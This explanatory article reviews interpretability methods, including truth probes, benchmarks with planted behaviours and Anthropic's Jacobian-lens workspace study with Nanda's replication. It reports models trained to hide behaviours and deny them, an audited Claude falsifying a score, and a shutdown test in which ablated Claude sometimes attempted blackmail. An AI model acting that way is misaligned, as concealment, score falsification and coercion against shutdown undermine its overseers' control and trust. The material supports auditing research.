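In the example, suppose X is 1 half the time and the researchers test only what the network outputs for each input. The three circuits that pass the usual test all have an error of 0, while an empty circuit, which always outputs 0, has an error of 0.5. If the researchers also test what happens when someone sets A or B, only the circuit with both nodes still has an error of 0.

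If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them. If even the best one has a large error, the right explanation was probably not among those tested. Researchers should also repeat the estimate with other samples and seeds to see how much it varies, and compare it with estimates from randomised networks.

The paper argues that identifiability is just as important even if a network runs one particular algorithm regardless of what observers ask, because the evidence still has to distinguish that algorithm from the other candidates. The harder, practical problem is that nobody knows beforehand which interventions would distinguish the candidates in a network with billions of parameters.

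### Disclosing the assumptions

Until researchers run such interventions, a causal claim depends on assumptions about what they would show. Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that authors should state these assumptions. They mainly object to authors reporting a good score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as if it established the cause. In one of their examples, an experiment by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, changing what seemed to be the correct direction for a feature had the expected effect on the output, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

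Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether an assumption was false, and three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so with caveats. The other two kept them separate, and both were written mainly to criticise a method.

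In a second audit, two people independently coded each of 30 papers. Again, no paper was found to have a section dedicated to its assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an argument about causes, depending on how strictly Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders saw only the title, abstract and basic publication details, so they could hardly have found a section in the body of a paper. They also agreed on only 57 percent of papers about how fully the assumptions were disclosed. The first audit is therefore better evidence about disclosure, although it had a single coder and a sample that Lin and Liu chose by hand. Lin and Liu say that neither audit measures how common the problem is in the field.

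Their proposed rule has five parts, and does not depend on the exact counts:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it is violated, or say what finding would count against it.
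5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For the spider swap, one numbered assumption would be that the "spider" direction contains none of the "8" direction. The fourth part requires evidence such as Gurnee and colleagues' finding that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions are substantive.

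The choice of label is also an assumption. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a forum post, argues that researchers have to define their variables before any causal analysis, and that this step is subjective. It concludes that reproducing how researchers labelled things will matter more than reproducing their repository. For example, even if a package reruns the swap of "spider" for "ant" exactly, the result does not show that "spider" was the right name for the direction.

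### Stable across prompts, seeds and models

Quirke's small transformer also provides an example of a claim that passes the earlier tests but fails this one. He trained it three times from different random seeds, and all three copies learned to add and subtract perfectly. In one copy, he found a compact state that carried the choice of operation and had the large effect reported above. In the other two, no strong state of this kind formed. The claim that a compact state stores the operation is therefore well supported for this one network, but not for networks that learn this task in general.

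A finding can also depend on the type of text. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat-formatted data but which did not generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. The settings of the measuring tool can matter too. In a study by Patrick Leask and colleagues that Lin and Liu discuss, about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one for the same model, so the number of features a researcher asks for partly determines which ones the model seems to have.

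*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists agreement between seeds, consistency between training checkpoints, and sensitivity to settings as measures of stability. Researchers should report these separately, because an average could hide that an effect is strong in one model and absent in two others.

### Capable of being wrong

If a claim attributes beliefs or judgements to a network, there should be circumstances in which the network's state is mistaken, because beliefs and judgements can be false. Carrying information is different. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it is so. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire, but we would not call it mistaken when there is no fire.

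Real examples that pass the first five tests and fail only this one are hard to find, but one is easy to construct. Imagine a network whose single internal node copies its input, 0 or 1, and passes it on as the output. The input can be decoded from the node, the network uses it, and the result is the same in every copy of the network. But the node always matches the input in ordinary operation, so it would be odd to say that the network believes the input is 1. An experimenter could force the node to be wrong, which would make the output wrong too, but that only repeats the test of use. For a claim about belief, errors should also occur without intervention.

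Researchers can test a claim about an internal state against the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answers "6". If it mistook the animal for an insect, the lens used to decode its internal state should show "ant" or another insect, and replacing this with "spider" should correct the answer. If the lens already shows "spider", the mistake probably arose later, when the model recalled the number of legs. Researchers can count how often the decoded content matches the mistake across many wrong answers, then compare this with the rate after they randomly reassign the wrong answers to other prompts.

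Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for a representation: the activations carry information about some property, the system uses this information to perform its task, and misrepresentation is possible. She includes the third because, if representation explains why a system succeeds, misrepresentation should explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone, so misrepresentation does not belong among the criteria for diagnosing representation.

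Anyone persuaded by this objection can stop at the fifth test and refer to information that the network uses. The objection is less convincing for "believes" or "notices", because these words imply that a mistake is possible.

The same work also criticises Harding for tying representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The experiment with the Spanish passage supports Harding on this point. The model used "Spanish" to name the language but not to continue the text, so whether it uses this representation depends on the task.

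### The search for a truth direction

Attempts to find out what language models believe show what can happen when researchers rely on a few of these tests. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a probe that could learn to tell true statements from false ones without anyone labelling them. They took a yes-or-no question and made two statements from it, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". The probe reads the model's activations for both and outputs the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that they are true. Training minimises

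(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is large if the probe assigns both statements a high probability of being true or both a low one. The second penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 every time. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is 0.01. A direction that met these conditions and whose outputs matched the facts looked like a good candidate for the model's own record of truth.

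Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues objected in 2023 that many other things satisfy the same conditions. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a city, a probe can output 1 and 0 for questions with the property, and 0 and 1 for the rest. Its total loss is exactly 0 because it is perfectly consistent, but its outputs have nothing to do with truth. They also showed the problem in experiments. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each question, the probe could learn to distinguish the words instead.

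Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labelled statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", and it was highly accurate, but their data contained no negations. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested this probe and the unsupervised probe of Burns and colleagues on new sentences. On a set of common facts, the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probe fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", even after the probe had seen other negated sentences in training. The unsupervised probe was also fragile under negation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) summarises these findings.

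Both kinds of probe had passed a decodability test by doing better than guessing, but neither had ruled out that it was detecting a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein list some properties that testing on negated statements would not rule out, such as "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify online". These are hard to separate from truth because researchers can only score a probe on settled facts, which tend to have all three properties. Herrmann and Levinstein still consider it possible that language models track truth, since that would help them predict text.

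They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things that the model should know.
- Coherence: it treats paraphrases alike, gives a statement and its negation opposite values, and works for combinations of statements.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
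- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

Use is already in the table of tests, and uniformity resembles stability, but across topics instead of seeds and models. Coherence has no counterpart in the table because it is specific to belief; a representation of "spider", for example, has no negation to be consistent with. Accuracy is compatible with the capacity for error, since a belief-like state can be mostly right and sometimes wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein start with true beliefs because these would explain the model's success, and they expect to extend the method to false ones.

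Neither they nor Harding includes random interventions among their criteria, because they are defining a kind of state, not listing ways an experiment can mislead. A claim therefore needs to pass the six tests, which reduce the chance that researchers have misread the network, and also meet the requirements set by the definition of the term, such as coherence for a belief or a limited capacity for a workspace.

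### Grading a claim instead of rejecting it

Hardly any method meets all these standards, so research would stop if journals refused everything that fell short. Researchers can instead use the tests to decide how strongly to word their conclusions. The table shows this for the spider prompt, assuming that a claim passes the tests in order.

| Tests passed so far | What the researchers can say |
|---|---|
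| Decodable above a control | "Spider" can be read from the trained network, and its training helped to put it there |
| Used and specific | Changing "spider" to "ant" changes the answer to match, and random changes of the same size do not |
| Better than rival explanations | The model reaches the answer through a step that identifies the animal |
| Stable | Models of the kinds tested do this on questions of this kind |
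| Capable of being wrong | The model identifies the animal, correctly or incorrectly, and answers accordingly |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defends a similar principle. Observations support claims about associations, and interventions support claims about causes and effects, though not necessarily predictions about new cases. The *Case Studies* page of the website Mechanistic Validity grades 13 published claims. Only two are "validated", and both concern small toy networks. One is "triangulated", meaning that several approaches provide converging evidence for it. Seven are "causally suggestive", and three are "proposed", including the claim that whatever a probe can decode is a representation. These grades are the site's own judgements, but they show that a strict standard can include grades for partial results.

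According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several of the tests, such as shuffling labels or randomising one block of a network, require no retraining and at most a single run of the model. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to suggest hypotheses. A team that notices "spider" in a lens can publish the observation without any interventions, as long as it does not present the observation as a finding about how the model thinks.

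The grade should reflect the weakest part of the evidence, because strength in one respect does not make up for a gap in another. Finding "spider" with a probe in 50 models would show that the reading is very stable, but not that any of the models uses it. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* page recommends writing the verdict at the lowest level the evidence allows and raising it only when further evidence permits. One of the site's examples is a network that learned to play Othello from lists of moves. Probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations. Mechanistic Validity grades the evidence as causally suggestive, but considers "world model" an inflated name for a decodable board position.

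## Benchmarks with known answers

The tests in the previous section can expose a weak claim, but they don't show how often the method behind it gives the right answer. Replication doesn't show this either, because nobody knows the right answer for a naturally trained network.

A benchmark scores methods on a fixed set of cases. In some benchmarks, the builders know the answer to every case because they made the network themselves. Other benchmarks lack known answers but test every method on the same models and inputs, with the same measure. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven circuit studies had followed the same procedure, and a common measure at least solves that problem.

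### Making networks with known contents

The surest way to know what a network computes is to write its weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that does this from programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One example program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It first marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiler turns the first step into a layer that works on one token at a time, and the second into an attention head. The residual stream has 14 dimensions. One holds the marks and another holds the fractions, so an interpretability method that places the marks anywhere else is wrong.

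Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most of their weights and activations are zero, and that their concepts never overlap, whereas those in language models seem to. A method could therefore do well by picking out whatever isn't zero. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that results on compiled networks may not generalise to naturally trained transformers.

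Gupta and colleagues instead train small networks to follow a known algorithm. They assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. They then run the network on one input, but replace a component's activation with the one it has on another input. They make the matching replacement in the algorithm and train the network to produce the same output as the algorithm. An earlier version of this procedure never tested the components without an assigned step, so those components could still contribute to the output. The stricter version also replaces their activations and penalises any change in the output.

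The resulting collection has 86 networks, each of which performs only one task. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the weights are distributed much as in a naturally trained network. But when the researchers replaced activations with zeros, a widely distrusted method, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely true.

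A third approach starts with a full-sized language model and trains a property into it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from invented documents that described it. Further training taught them not to confess. These models are far closer to a commercial chatbot than the small networks are, but less is known about them, because the builders know what each model tends to do but not which of its components produce the behaviour.

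Benchmark models also need to be checked for whether they show their planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and exceed the rate of an unmodified Qwen model by at least 20 percentage points. Only seven passed. Training in the behaviour can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) shows pairs of models with similar rates of the planted behaviour, where one model in the pair had lost its fluency. A tool that found something odd in the damaged model might have detected the loss of fluency rather than the planted behaviour.

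### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which mostly uses ordinary models and a fixed measure. It has four tasks: completing the sentences about John and Mary described earlier, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 and three newer open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Every input is paired with a fixed second input, called a counterfactual, from which the experimenter takes replacement activations. Researchers can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on held-out data.

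One track asks which connections in a network perform a task. It uses the faithfulness ratio described earlier, except that it first subtracts the result for an empty circuit ∅, in which every component has been replaced. If m is the score for the right answer minus the score for the counterfactual's answer, C is the circuit and N is the full network, then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A value of 1 corresponds to the earlier 100 percent. Because f depends on the circuit size the researcher allows, the benchmark measures it at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and computes two areas. The first is the area under the curve of f, where a higher value means the circuits do the task better. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where a lower value means the circuits behave more like the model.

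Suppose f is 0.5 for circuits with up to half of the connections and 1 for larger ones. The first area is then 0.75 and the second is 0.25. If f is instead 1.5 for the smaller circuits, because they leave out connections that hurt performance, the first area rises to 1.25 but the second is still 0.25. Earlier studies often mixed up these two goals.

Random circuits scored about 0.7 on the second measure. The best method overall estimates each connection's effect from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes. On Llama 3.1, this method scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the task.

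Mueller and colleagues also included one small network with a known circuit, built in the manner of *InterpBench*. They scored each method on it by how well it ranked the real connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for guessing. The other scores in their table measure how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so only the known circuit tests whether a method finds the right connections. Its results don't match the others well. A method that replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect got 0.02 on GPT-2 with the John and Mary sentences, which is almost perfect on that measure, but 0.28 on the known circuit, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suspect that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that measuring connections one at a time misses how they work together. The two scores don't contradict each other, since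 they come from different networks.

### Finding a variable inside a model

The other track tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, which is closer to the question of whether it has "spider" in mind. This track adds a fifth task, on the country, continent and language of cities. Mueller and colleagues write down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, and a method has to find the model's features that act as one of the algorithm's variables.

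When the task is addition, that variable is the carried 1. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the algorithm carries 1 and gets 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If an experimenter makes the algorithm add 17 and 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, it gets 32. The experimenter then runs the language model on 17 + 25 and sets the proposed features to the values they have on 30 + 47. If the model also outputs 32, the features pass that trial. The score is the percentage of trials in which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

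The table gives scores for Llama 3.1, averaged over layers. Trained directions come from a method that uses the proposed algorithm to learn which directions to change. The same procedure learned which ordinary dimensions of the activation vector and which sparse-autoencoder features to select. The last column is a baseline that replaces the whole vector.

| Variable | Trained directions | Ordinary dimensions | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
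|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right choice (colour questions) | 78 | 57 | 56 | 49 |
| Letter of the right choice (colour questions) | 90 | 85 | 74 | 74 |
| Position of the right choice (science questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Letter of the right choice (science questions) | 88 | 85 | 74 | 68 |
| The carried 1 | 52 | 52 | 41 | 35 |
| A city's continent | 69 | 64 | 64 | 52 |
| A city's country | 54 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
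| A city's language | 60 | 57 | 48 | 48 |

Sparse autoencoders are supposed to break an activation into more meaningful parts than its raw numbers, but they did not do better on average for any of these variables. Results on Gemma 2 were similar. This is a serious result for a popular method, but it has limits. Mueller and colleagues used public autoencoders, including the Llama Scope collection whose labels misled Ronge and colleagues, and better autoencoders might score higher. In the best single layer, autoencoder features sometimes scored slightly higher than the raw numbers.

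All methods did poorly on the carried 1, and on Gemma they were at chance. Because the benchmark has no known answer for how these models add, the low scores could mean either that the methods failed to find the variable or that the models don't add by carrying and so have no such variable to find.

### Later results

Few teams have competed on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports submissions from three teams on circuits and one on variables. Combining several ways of scoring connections improved the circuits, though the best method depended on the measure. The team working on variables added non-linear functions to the trained directions, which raised the scores in Llama from 75 to 84 for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language.

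*From Directions to Regions* (2026) reported that a new method beat autoencoders on the colour questions and the cities. Like autoencoders, the method learns its features without being told what to look for. It also beat the trained directions on continents, and for Llama it came within two points of them on the other variables. These results come from the benchmark's validation data rather than its hidden test set. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the circuit track to test another way of estimating importance, and noted that the track works with whole attention heads and layers. A good score on that track is therefore weak evidence that a method can find something as fine as a single concept.

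### High scores for the wrong reason

When a language model correctly solves a new arithmetic problem, we know at least that it can solve that problem. An interpretability score is less direct evidence, because researchers want to understand naturally trained networks, and they don't know what those networks learned. They can force a network to learn a chosen algorithm, but then they don't know whether it still resembles a naturally trained one.

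A method can also score well by computing a variable itself instead of finding it in the model. On this benchmark, a method that builds the carried 1 out of other information could score as well as one that finds it. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are so flexible that they might find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. A flexible probe has the same fault when it memorises its training examples. Arad and colleagues want more controls before concluding that the improved scores reflect variables the model uses.

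Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. He generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and built a perfect one by copying the true features into it. One SAEBench test measures how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association, such as that between being a doctor and being male. At its standard setting, this test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some other settings, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores. A second test's scores had almost no relation to quality at its standard setting. Researchers who used these two tests to choose between designs could have picked the worse one. Tests based on simple probes did much better, although Chanin cautions that even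 these might be misleading on real language models.

### Planted and natural properties

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models trained for a narrow purpose with the models they came from. The differences in activations revealed each model's purpose, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training has many purposes and would leave weaker, more scattered traces.

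In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small open models. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the resulting models showed each quirk about equally often, and tried to detect the quirks with four techniques, including the Jacobian lens. Success depended strongly on the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had worked them into the model's original training data, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were usually much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A technique's score on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on how the quirks were planted.

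*AuditBench* reports similar results. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models that were trained on documents and had the weaker kind of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference for models trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator failed to use well, so their scores measure the tool and its user together.

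A benchmark can avoid planted behaviours by testing predictions of natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) proposes judging explanations by counterfactual experiments, and scores a tool by how much it helps a predictor. The correct answer is whatever the model does when someone changes its input. This tests whether an explanation predicts behaviour, but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

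### What a failure shows

Gupta and colleagues accept that a method that works on their small networks may not work on large ones. But they argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in a simple network will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model.

This is mostly right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader thinks a method is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable on large models. A reliable method would pass the test on small networks 95 percent of the time, and an unreliable one would pass 60 percent of the time because the test is easy. A pass raises the reader's confidence that the method is reliable from 50 percent to only 61 percent, but a failure lowers it to 11 percent.

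Small networks can be harder for a method in some ways, though the argument assumes they never are. In the networks Gupta and colleagues built, the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks scored perfectly. This could explain why two methods that rely on gradients did badly. If a quirk like this makes even a reliable method fail 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the reader's confidence in the method only to 43 percent. Researchers should therefore find out why a method failed before rejecting it.

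### From a score to a claim about cognition

A benchmark score is evidence of how reliable a method is on cases like those in the benchmark. It is relevant to a claim about a model's thoughts only insofar as that claim relies on the method's readings.

Suppose researchers build some networks that identify the animal before counting its legs and others that give the number without identifying the animal. A lens shows the animal in 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. If Claude resembles these networks in the relevant ways, a lens reading of "spider" multiplies by 9 the odds that Claude identifies the animal first. A reader who doubts the resemblance should use a factor closer to 1.

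The odds that Claude has a workspace would rise much less, because a network without one could also identify the animal. Testing a method for detecting workspaces would require building two networks, one with a workspace and one without, that answer the same questions equally well. None of the benchmarks described here contains such a pair.

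## The Jacobian lens and the claimed workspace: what others could confirm

No benchmark tests for a workspace, so the evidence that Claude has one comes from experiments on Claude itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes dozens of these experiments. Some outsiders have tried the method and several of the experiments on open models, with mixed results.

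### The average Jacobian

Suppose a researcher makes a tiny change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the last layer's activations at every position t′ from t onward. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, so it can be described by a matrix called the Jacobian, written ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the last layer moves per unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ.

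The Jacobian for a single text mixes two effects. More "spider" in an activation makes the model somewhat more likely to say "spider" in many contexts, but after a question about legs it mainly makes "8" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the first effect, the general tendency of an activation to make the model say a word now or later. They therefore took an average:

J_ℓ = the average, over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t, of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t

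In an invented example with two texts, a push along one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in both texts, "8" by 5 in the first only, and "silk" by 5 in the second only. "Spider" has the second-largest increase in each text but the largest on average, at 3 compared with 2.5 for "8" and "silk".

To read an activation, one multiplies it by this average and then treats the result as if it came from the last layer:

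lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens. Each token's row of W_U J_ℓ is its J-lens vector, the direction that researchers swap or remove in the experiments.

The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before using it. In his commentary on the paper, Nanda gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where a model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan", although "basketball" would be an odd next word there. He points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens on the paper's tests.

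An older alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output from each layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that this lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Nanda attributes this to the map picking up whatever usually follows from an activation, including the results of computation the model hasn't done yet. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further computation, so it reflects more closely what the activation contains now.

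The paper calls the set of things the lens can pick out the "J-space". A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole stream, and almost any activation is some combination of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such combination. In the layers they measured, this part explained at most 10 percent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained. Because the J-space depends on the vocabulary and on a maximum number of vectors, which the researchers call somewhat arbitrary, it is not a component that someone could find in the network's architecture.

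### Swaps and ablations in Claude

If the J-space is a workspace, reports and reasoning should depend mostly on this small part of the activation. To test reports, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens, from Claude's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which had a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and the remainder. They asked Claude to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped its choice for another sport using one part or the other, scaled to the same size. The new sport reached the top five answers in 59 percent of trials with the J-space part and 5 percent with the remainder. With the J-lens vectors themselves, the figure was 88 percent.

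The J-space should have some advantage here, since the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Reasoning is a harder test because the intermediate step never appears in Claude's output. On 90 two-step prompts, the researchers built a probe for each intermediate step and split it the same way. Swapping the J-space part changed Claude's answer to match the new step in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder again but held the J-space at its normal values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into it, success fell to 6 percent. This is the paper's best evidence that the J-space carries the intermediate step, because it shows that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

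A workspace should also make one representation available for many purposes. In an example from Anthropic's post, swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full experiment had 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 percent, and doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Failures were concentrated in trials where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap. Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

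In the ablation experiment, the researchers removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token position, over a range of layers. They spared the vectors for words Claude was about to say, so that they would not simply block its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment and finding answers in a passage barely changed. On translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, the ablated Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less if Claude could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

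In Anthropic's summary, Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" but could still recall simple facts. The results don't divide that neatly, because performance fell on trivia questions without answer options but not on picking the odd one out of a list. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of "automatic" processing in a language model. Under that definition, it would be true by definition, and therefore not a discovery, that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. To keep the claim testable, someone would have to sort the tasks into flexible and automatic before seeing the ablation results.

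The paper lists limits besides the restriction to single tokens. Some readings make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. In the first third of the layers the lens finds almost nothing, either because nothing reportable is there or because the lens doesn't work that far from the output. The researchers looked at the data before choosing the boundary between the workspace and the last layers, which prepare the next word. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

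### What the repository cannot check

The unmaintained companion code, *jacobian-lens*, includes a notebook that shows how to fit and read the lens. One sample prompt in the README is about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". The prompt sets are probably the most useful part for a sceptic, because they show how the researchers worded their questions. The README has no instructions for swaps or ablations, so anyone repeating them must work from the paper's formulas or any documentation in the prompt files.

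Several claims about Claude remain out of reach:

- All the success rates above, and the finding that the workspace lies between roughly 38 and 92 percent of the way through the layers.
- The comparison of a model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to the paper, the J-space exists before this stage but acquires the assistant's point of view during it.
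- The safety audits, in which words such as "manipulation" appeared in the lens while Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a score.
- An experiment in which training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethics when interrupted also made it more honest when nobody interrupted it.

For the audits, full transcripts and lens readings would at least let outsiders check how the researchers chose their examples.

### Nanda's four claims

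Before publication, Anthropic sent an advance draft to the experts whose responses it published as Dehaene and colleagues. Nanda, one of them, used the draft to replicate parts of the work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, two researchers he was mentoring. He works for a competitor, which gives him little reason to flatter Anthropic, but he writes that he already suspected that something like this existed and did not need much convincing. He divides the paper into four claims:

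| Claim | Content | Nanda's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | Models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results while they process a token | Persuaded |
| Methodological | The logit lens and the Jacobian lens can both find this space, and the Jacobian lens is better at it | Persuaded |
| Pragmatic | The Jacobian lens is useful in practice, for example in safety audits | Somewhat persuaded |
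| Philosophical | The cognitive space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion |

Nanda thinks the J-space is only a rough approximation of the cognitive space, but the first claim can be true even so. He is also unconvinced by some of the paper's finer points about the structure of the space, which he thinks may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. The last claim can be false even if the other three are true.

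The pragmatic claim rests partly on a test in which Claude, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and remarked in 71 percent of them that the situation was a test. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The remarks fell to 3 percent of runs, and Claude attempted blackmail in 13. They conclude that Claude had behaved well partly because it was aware of being tested.

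Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation. Removing these directions makes Claude less likely to write the corresponding words, and because its behavior depends partly on the text it has already written, it may act differently when it hasn't written "this is a test". He still expects some real effect, since Claude never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 original runs where it made no such remark. If the true rate in those runs had been 7 percent, as in the ablated runs, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 2 percent, assuming the runs were independent. Removing a similar number of unrelated word directions would help show whether the effect is specific to awareness of the test.

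Nanda expects auditors to use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses, with many false positives. In his favourite example, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some search results without explanation. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", and Nanda says he would not have thought of a prompt injection (an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads) on his own. For this purpose, a reading only needs to suggest something the auditor can check by other means. The planted quirks described in the previous section are a reason for caution, because whether the lens could detect them depended on how researchers had trained them into the model.

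### The replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Nanda's team fitted a lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 texts of 128 tokens. They had to write new test questions that suited the model. For the reading tests, they scored the lens by the harmonic mean of the correct word's rank, which a few excellent ranks can keep low even when others are terrible. If the correct word ranks first on one prompt and thousandth on another, the harmonic mean is about 2. For swaps, they measured the change in the probability of the new correct answer.

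| Experiment | Result on Qwen | Nanda's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item after a swap | Weak but positive effect | |
| Layers that form distinct groups | Similar groups, but less clean | The workspace seems to consist of two or three overlapping bands |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success | |
| Intermediate words in another language | Success in both reading and swapping | |
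| Typos | Success | |
| Associations | Poor scores | Counts it as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than others |
| Two-step facts | Weak effect, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate | The facts were probably too easy |
| Planned rhymes in poetry | Failure | Perhaps an error by the team or a weaker model |
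| Steps in arithmetic | Failure | The same |

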